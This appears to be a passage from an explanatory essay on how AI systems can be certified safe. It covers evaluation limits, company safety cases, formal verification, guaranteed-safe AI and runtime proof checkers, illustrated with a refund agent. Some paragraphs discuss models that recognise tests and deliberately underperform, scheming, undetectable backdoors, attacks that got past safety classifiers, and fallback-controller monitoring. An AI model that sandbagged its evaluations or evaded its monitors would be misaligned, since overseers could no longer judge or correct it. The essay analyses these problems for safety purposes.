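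*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches why no verifier can correctly judge the safety of every AI model. Suppose a verifier could read any model's code and say correctly whether the model is safe on every input. Someone could then write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves safely if it is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong either way. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows that any such verifier could also be used to tell whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that.

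*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November. The safe stayed closed in every test run, the longest of which was a million steps. In general, running a program for long enough will eventually show that it opens the safe if it ever does, but no method of checking evidence can clear every program that never does.

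*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem does not make the question unanswerable for a particular program. A program with no means of opening the safe is plainly harmless, and a proof that one particular refund agent is safe would not contradict the theorem.

The theorem also applies to programs that may run forever, whereas the refund agent reads and writes a limited number of tokens. Someone could in principle check every case, but there are 10^500 prompts. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule checkable, although a checker that is never wrong must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. The number of prompts is therefore a more serious problem for the retailer than undecidability.

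### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Tests of a model's capabilities have a similar asymmetry, because a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failing model might have succeeded if the testers had known how to give it better instructions, further training or better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model).

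The main example is a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. An official who had treated the 5% as an upper limit would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle be enough, because evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. But an AI system that pursued harmful goals of its own might use abilities that no human had drawn out, or might recognise the tests and deliberately do badly on them. In either case, evaluators can only test for the threats they have thought of.

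*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found several of these problems in one of Google DeepMind's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DeepMind had argued that its model was incapable of scheming against its developers. According to the review, nine of the eleven tests of the model's awareness of its situation measured essentially one ability, noticing that a task can't be completed without changing a configuration file. The review also calls the argument circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and a motive to underperform on these tests.

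In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found that developers seldom explained even how they got from test results to a conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its high-risk threshold, without explaining why or saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic named thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't say what those thresholds meant.

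Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies were underestimating their models. On some AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. The score on DeepMind's one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one. These examples all come from reports at least a year old, and Stein-Perlman picked them to illustrate the problem. They show that elicitation can change a score severalfold, but not how often it does.

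### When a developer cannot rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" that capability threshold.

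Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. This didn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic activated the protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It added classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information and strengthened its defences against theft of the weights. The company said it might lift the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It also ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

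Sceptics of testing have reason to like this rule, because it requires safeguards when evidence of safety is missing. But tests still determine which models are far enough below the threshold, and ASL-4 was ruled out in the usual way.

Some researchers had already expected such rule-outs to become untenable. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was roughly right for several capabilities. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

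Anthropic ruled it out anyway, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, but some thought sufficiently powerful scaffolding might already bring it close. On one test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance. To avoid depending on such a subjective judgement, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which it had promised for models more capable than Opus 4.5.

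Later that month, Anthropic revised the policy itself. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and committed to regular risk reports covering capabilities, threats and safeguards together. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and it kept its existing biological safeguards on the related model Fable 5.1.

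The last time OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous capability in a model, it would have been wrong to treat the inconclusive results as reassuring. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had determined that Astra did pose a critical risk and planned to limit access to the model's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026).

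If a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the capability from causing harm. That argument usually depends on tests too, and someone may still find an input that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility for its ASL-3 classifiers after people it had paid to attack them found a small number of potentially effective ways through.

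### Margins, elicitation and access to internals

Defenders of testing can reply that developers leave a safety margin. Developers can stop well short of a dangerous threshold and test again before a model has had time to cross it. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, Anthropic required a full reassessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. The policy defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in methods for drawing out a model's capabilities.

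A margin works only if weaker warning signs appear before the dangerous capability, early enough for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that a single breakthrough may produce the warning signs and the danger together. A margin is an example of the added assumption that the logical argument requires. The strict claim remains unproven, but critics can see which assumption to challenge, and the record of earlier models provides some evidence about whether it holds.

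Developers can also try harder to elicit dangerous behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions without the usual safety training and used the highest score any version achieved. This raises the lower bound on the model's capabilities. To get an upper bound, the developer has to change the claim from "the model cannot do this" to "nobody with fewer resources than our testers can make it do this". The second claim is often the useful one for assessing misuse. It fails if attackers steal the weights and can then retrain the model as the testers did, and it doesn't cover what a model might do on its own.

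Of these replies, only access to a model's internals could satisfy the strict claim as it stands. Someone who understood the mechanism well enough might prove, without relying on tests, that no input can set off the failure. Current methods fall well short of this. Srivastava analyses probes, which look for signs of a trigger in a model's internal activity. If a probe is right 90% of the time both with and without the trigger, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the harm in use to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

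This is again a statistical claim, and the method needs samples from actual use. If the retailer had correct verdicts on about 18,000 randomly sampled cases from that use, it could reach the same precision without the probe. Somebody would also have to measure the probe's accuracy, which is difficult for a trigger that nobody has found. The 2022 backdoor paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that for some models, detecting a backdoor is infeasible even with complete access to the weights.

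The remaining reply is that no medicine or aircraft meets the strict standard, so officials should issue a statistical certificate instead of a strict one. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that tests alone are enough, because the failure rates expected of aircraft are too low to demonstrate by testing.

A low average also gives little protection against people who keep trying. The retailer can absorb some €20 losses and limit how often a customer may try. Neither measure helps much when one successful attempt could give somebody a working biological weapon.

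## The case for proof in place of testing

A proof might support a strict certificate where tests can't. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies its specification on every input in a stated range. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and critical software.

### How one proof covers infinitely many inputs

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Most of them multiply and add, and others apply a fixed function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

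y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a).

Nobody can test every pair of inputs, because there are infinitely many. But a verifier can push the whole range through the calculation at once, a method called interval arithmetic:

- 2a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so 2a − b lies between −1 and 2.
- ReLU(2a − b) therefore lies between 0 and 2.
- ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 1.
- The difference y therefore lies between −1 and 2.

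Each step holds for every number in the range, so the conclusion (for example, that y is at most 2.5) holds for every input.

The true range is narrower. Since a is never negative, ReLU(a) is simply a, so y equals a − b when 2a is at least b, and −a otherwise. The largest possible value is 1 (at a = 1, b = 0) and the smallest is −0.5 (at a = 0.5, b = 1). So y is also at most 1.5, but interval arithmetic can't prove it. Its upper limit of 2 comes from setting a to 1 in the first term and to 0 in the second, which is impossible because a has the same value in both terms.

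Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that it never proves a false statement, but it is incomplete and fails to prove some true ones. In those cases the result is "unknown", which isn't evidence of danger.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a tighter method called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is never above (2/3)(x + 1). Replacing x with 2a − b gives

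y ≤ (2/3)(2a − b + 1) − a = (a − 2b + 2)/3,

which is at most 1. The two appearances of a now partly cancel, and the proof that y is at most 1.5 goes through. The line x/2 lies below ReLU, and using it gives y ≥ −b/2, so y is at least −0.5. In this small example both limits are exact.

The straight lines also leave gaps in larger networks. A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer if it has enough time, then splits the problem into cases. Here it would treat 2a ≥ b and 2a < b separately, since y follows a single straight-line formula in each case. But a network with 50 ReLUs that could each be active or inactive may need 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

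### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 553 networks and 3,618 problems. Each problem has a property to prove or refute within a time limit. The table shows some of the networks and their sizes in parameters (mostly weights).

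| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change, from one pixel to all 150,528 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network's estimate of the distance to the car in the image stays close to the distance requested |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in range, or moves in the right direction, as sensor readings change |
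| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |

The organisers set these problems, and the tools did not necessarily solve them. In one completed proof, Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a property of an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters, taken from an earlier edition of the competition.

Language models are also transformers, and the ones in Kaneko's backdoor experiments were roughly 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the table. The team that supplied the vision transformers had made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

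Many of the properties are also narrow. A proof that small changes don't alter the label a model gives one photograph covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to that photograph. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a proof that small changes to one request don't change the verdict. It wouldn't show that the verdict was right or cover the next customer's request.

Loose bounds get much looser as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some intermediate steps and compared the final bounds with those from CROWN alone. The difference was negligible for a two-layer network, up to about 6 for a four-layer network and almost 800 for a six-layer network. The six-layer bounds were still valid but too loose to be useful.

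A reported proof can be weaker than it sounds. The competition's rules call for evidence of a counterexample but not of a proof, although a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved from sampled outputs, and its developer calls those results "high-confidence but unsound".

Another weakness is that many proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Some verifiers account for rounding, and it matters mainly when an output is close to the limit, so Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he argues, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that it makes the conclusions irrelevant to real networks. Still, the problem was serious enough that the organisers changed their rules. If a counterexample breaks a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it now gets full marks, and so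 can a tool that reported a proof of the same property.

Language models have far too many possible inputs to query one by one, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that the range of inputs needs a structure the verifier can exploit, such as a formal grammar. The retailer could impose such a structure by replacing free text with a strict form, but it would then have little need for a language model.

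### Guaranteed safe AI

Most advocates of proof don't intend to verify a large language model directly. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification. People would write the specification with help from AI, and hardware would block any code whose proof failed. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of language models look too messy to verify.

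Advocates of proof argue that even a hostile superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem. A proof may take an enormous search to find, but it is easy to check. The checker for one widely used system of formal mathematics is about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use code from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker, the hardware and the specification.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop this into a broader programme. The 17 authors include Omohundro and Tegmark as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

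- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model is necessary because harm usually depends on facts outside the output, such as whether the kettle really did arrive broken.

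The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker. An estimate that is certain to approach a correct limit as the computation continues is weaker still, because nobody may know how close it has come. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at level 1 and a proven limit on probability at level 9. They consider anything below level 8 too weak for a strong guarantee.

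A proven limit on probability resembles the retailer's statistical certificate, but the limit can be wrong because the world model is wrong, whereas the certificate can be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging for systems governed by well-understood physics, but less so for a retailer's system, whose world model has to include dishonest customers.

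### Proofs about a model of the world

The best-known written criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which objects that a proof applies to a formal model of a system, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't cover the landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

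Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replied on the forum LessWrong with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be precise, because it can be designed to overestimate the range of what might happen. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. If that is correct, a proof that the system is safe at every temperature below 50 will hold in reality, even if nobody knows the actual temperature.

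Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if one could. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built around it is too hard for current technology.

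Ammann is right that ruling out harm can take much less knowledge than predicting it. But the proof covers only the routes to harm that someone has put in the model. Dickson mentions that a harmful DNA sequence could also reach human cells through gene editing, without a viral protein.

Like interval arithmetic, overestimating also prevents the verifier from approving some things that are safe. This could make the method impractical for the refund agent. A cautious model would allow that any given kettle may or may not have arrived broken. Paying the refund might then reward a fraud and refusing it might rob an honest customer, so the verifier could approve neither decision.

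An error in the model also weakens the guarantee by an amount that Dalrymple and colleagues work out in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

To have 95% assurance over a day of 100,000 decisions, the retailer would need a model wrong at most about once in two million steps. By the rule of three, establishing that through testing alone would require nearly six million tests without an error. A proof can therefore leave the testing problem in place unless there are other grounds for trusting the model, such as established physics.

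### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, has a more general complaint about this approach: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses any hope of verifying the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees, because guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on doing so.

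Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so others can inspect them. That is an advantage, but how much it helps depends on whether the assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. Suppose the retailer proves that its payment software never refunds more than the customer paid. The proof depends on the order records being correct, which an accountant can check. A proof that the agent pays only honest claims would depend on a model of honesty, which nobody knows how to check.

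The argument over machines that make DNA to order shows the same pattern. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro replied that they had meant only that a machine should provably make nothing but sequences from an approved list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. This is far more feasible, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

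Dickson also asks how customers would know that a proof describes the system they are using, especially if they reach it over the internet. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which could tie a proof to a particular machine. But the customer would then have to trust that hardware, and attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems through their hardware.

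### Short guarantees and fallback controllers

Dickson expects, at best, "guarantees about rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Ammann replies that short guarantees may be enough if the system can always return to safety. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system while a verifier checks a couple of steps ahead, confirming only that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the verifier can't confirm this, the trusted controller takes over. It also takes over if a separate monitor finds that the world model's predictions diverge from what happens.

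This answers the objection for systems with a safe state to return to, such as a drone that can land. The retailer has one too, because the agent can pass a doubtful request to a clerk before any money moves. But a fallback controller can't undo an irreversible action, such as giving someone working instructions for a weapon. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for problems such as running power grids and supply chains.

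In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates point to well-understood, closed problems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to current and near-future AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The same comment also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But most people would take "guarantee" to mean something considerably stronger.

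### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent attempt to demonstrate this approach is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. The programme originally aimed to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in order to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

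ARIA has since cancelled a planned competition for teams to develop specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million originally set aside for the specialised AI work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

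*Safeguarded AI*, the public page for ARIA's programme, reports that the agency dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The existing projects on physical systems will run to completion, and the programme ends in late 2027.

The original plan may still have been technically possible, and ARIA attributes the changes mainly to the speed of AI progress. But the new projects are in a field where proof had already succeeded. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even in a manned helicopter. Guaranteeing an AI system's effects on a complicated physical or social world is harder, and no one has yet demonstrated it.

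### When proofs become cheap

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library, and they predicted that AI would soon prove properties of programs far better and faster than people. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect that finding proofs would no longer require human experts. AI is also improving the verifiers. Two people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took about two months to build the tool that placed second in the 2026 competition.

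For ordinary software this could matter a great deal. Until recently the effort of proving a program correct grew badly with the size of the program, so few organisations attempted it. The retailer could now reasonably ask an AI to write payment software with proofs that it never refunds the same item twice and never pays out more than the customer spent. The retailer wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small, well-tested checker would confirm the proofs. (An AI can also attach a proof to a single answer and leave the rest of its behaviour unverified.)

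Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the refund agent itself. No prover can prove a false statement, so if some wording makes the agent pay a bogus claim, there is no proof that it never will. Such a wording probably exists, because current models often fail on reworded questions. The first obstacle to a strict certificate for the agent is therefore its behaviour, which better provers don't change.

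When a system meets its specification, the specification becomes the weak point. Ammann's revised plan states that as proof becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions." People have to examine both carefully, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass every check.

AI may help here too, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Dickson accepts that AI is useful for finding proofs but sees much less evidence that it can help with modelling and specification, which he considers the harder part. Recent successes in mathematics are consistent with his view, because a famous theorem usually comes with a precise statement that mathematicians already agree on.

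*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that verification requires a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that if people had one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." This is true of a complete definition, but not of many useful limits on behaviour. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a cat, but anyone can require that changing one pixel shouldn't change the label.

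### Why a specification of harm stays incomplete

A requirement that an AI never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. Requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. Developers could also use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system that optimises against the substitute might find cases where it does not match real harm.

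Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. Young treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the specification as another variable I. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that H(O) is above zero,

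I(O; I) < H(O).

If half of all claims for broken kettles are false, whether a given claim should be paid is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. If photographs settle 80% of claims and leave the rest as uncertain as before, a rule that relies on photographs removes 0.8 bits. A more sophisticated program that uses only the same photographs can't remove the remaining 0.2 bits.

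However, uncertainty alone doesn't make the gap permanent. If customers filmed themselves unpacking every kettle and the film always showed what had happened, the rule would remove the whole bit of uncertainty. The strict inequality depends on Young's further assumption that harm is external to the specification, so that some relevant information is always unavailable. This assumption is plausible for harm in general, but not for every particular harm. For example, the retailer can completely define the harm of a refund larger than the payment. Young's paper is a three-page summary of ongoing work and states the theorem without a full proof.

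If proofs were easy to produce, the specification would be almost the only obstacle left for the payment software. For the agent, the retailer would also need a system that meets the specification, and would have to find out whether each kettle arrived broken.

Young suggests limiting what a system can do instead of trying to define everything it shouldn't. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high, whatever the reason, and hardware could similarly cap a robot's speed, force and reach. The retailer could set its payment software to stop automatic refunds once they reach €5,000 in a day, and could prove that the limit always holds. This would cap the daily loss to fraud without requiring a definition of fraud, but honest customers who claimed after the limit was reached would have to wait for a clerk.

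## The case for checking every decision as it is made

A retailer can use an agent that is sometimes wrong if something else catches each wrong decision before any money moves. The retailer then only has to know whether each decision is correct as it is made, and it can ignore nearly all of the 10^500 possible prompts because the agent will never receive them.

Computer scientists had this idea long before language models. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studied program checkers. A checker takes a program, an input and the program's output, and tests whether that output is right. It may run the program on related inputs, but it doesn't depend on the program being reliable. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, a checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for a particular input, whereas formal verification establishes correctness on all inputs before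 the program runs.

Checking is worthwhile only when it is easier than doing the task, since otherwise the checker could replace the program. It is often far easier. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying the proposed factors together to check them takes an instant.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method, or a trillion steps when n is 10,000. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether C is correct without computing the product.

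The checker fills a column r with n entries, tossing a coin to set each one to 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If the two differ, C cannot be the product of A and B.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the program instead returns (4, 4) and (9, 9). There are four equally likely choices of r:

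| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 9) | Error caught |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 18) | Error missed |

The test catches this error half the time, and it catches any other wrong product at least as often. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, say in column j. When the checker multiplies the row containing d by r, it gets d times the jth coin toss plus a contribution from the other tosses. For any given outcome of the other tosses, the total when the jth toss is 0 differs by d from the total when it is 1. The two totals therefore can't both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

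If each round uses fresh coin tosses, a wrong product passes all 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Each round takes about 3n² steps. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about six billion steps, roughly 1/170 as many as redoing the multiplication would take.

The one-in-a-million probability comes from coins that the checker tosses itself, so it holds for every pair of matrices, including any that an adversary picks. The 0.1% bound on the refund agent's harm rate, by contrast, depends on the mix of requests and on a fair sample of them. Thirty rounds lower the checker's probability of error to about one in a billion, a rate that would take three billion clean cases to demonstrate by testing. If a program multiplied 100,000 pairs a day and got every one wrong, a checker using 30 rounds would let through a wrong product about once in 29 years.

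The coin tosses have to stay secret until the program has given its answer. A program with advance access to r = (1, 1) could return the wrong rows (4, 4) and (9, 9) and pass every time.

### Completeness and soundness

Some claims are hard to check without help from the system that makes them. In an interactive proof, the checker questions an untrusted "prover", which may have far more computing power, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

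*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic example of a prover who claims that two networks have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair. But the checker can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the structures differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. If the test is repeated twenty times, a prover who is guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time.

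Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two properties that such a checker needs:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover exists that can get the checker to accept the correct answer on every input.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

"Every prover" includes one that knows exactly how the checker works and has unlimited computing power. Freivalds' test is complete, and its soundness error after k rounds is (1/2)^k.

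### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues apply these definitions to trained models. A self-proving model gives an answer, then responds to queries from a checker that people have written for that task and proved sound. The model's "verifiability" is the share of inputs from a specified distribution on which the checker accepts its answer.

Soundness holds on every input, but verifiability is only an average over inputs, because a trained model can't be expected to match the ideal prover on all of them. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of tasks and the soundness error is one in a million. If the model handles 100,000 tasks a day, the verifier rejects about 10,000 of its answers and, on average, accepts at most one wrong answer every ten days.

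If the mix of tasks changes, the model may succeed on only half of them, and rejections would then rise to 50,000 a day. The soundness error would stay the same, which is a great advantage over a statistical certificate. When customers discover a trick that works on the refund agent, harmful payments increase, whereas a system with a sound checker only becomes less useful.

After a rejection, the user can ask the model again or look for a better model. Each new attempt is another chance for the check to accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error has to be small. If it is one in a million, the chance of accepting a wrong answer in a hundred attempts is at most one in 10,000.

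Amit and colleagues tested their training methods only on simple arithmetic. Shu and colleagues tested much stronger models on 100 proof tasks from 15 families of problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, passed 62 on average, including 21 of the 40 tasks that needed several rounds of questions. In eight of those 40, it found the right method in the run that Shu and colleagues analysed but failed to complete an acceptable proof, so a sound checker rejects plenty of work that is nearly right.

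Training a model to make its answers easy to check can make them less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained to be both correct and checkable got 60% of grade-school maths problems right, against 80% for one trained only to be correct. They instead had one model solve each problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form. Rewriting barely changed accuracy, which went from 57.0% to 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

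Their checker was itself a trained model, so it has no proven soundness error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also train their checkers, because many tasks have no specification precise enough for a hand-written one. For safety-critical uses, they would like a checker that is hard to fool on any input rather than on average, but in training they can measure the worst case only over the labelled examples available. Anyone who relies on a learned checker therefore has to evaluate it, which brings back all the difficulties of certifying a model on test results.

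### Coverage that holds on average

Conformal prediction, a popular statistical method, can look like a guarantee for each decision. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with, say, 95% probability. For the refund agent, the set might be "pay", "refuse" or both, and a clerk could decide the cases where it is both.

The retailer first collects 999 past requests with known verdicts and scores how implausible the agent found the correct verdict in each. It takes the 950th lowest score as a threshold. For a new request, the set includes every verdict whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct verdict is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions when ranked with the 999 old scores. So the set has at least a 95% chance of including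 the correct verdict, however good or bad the agent is.

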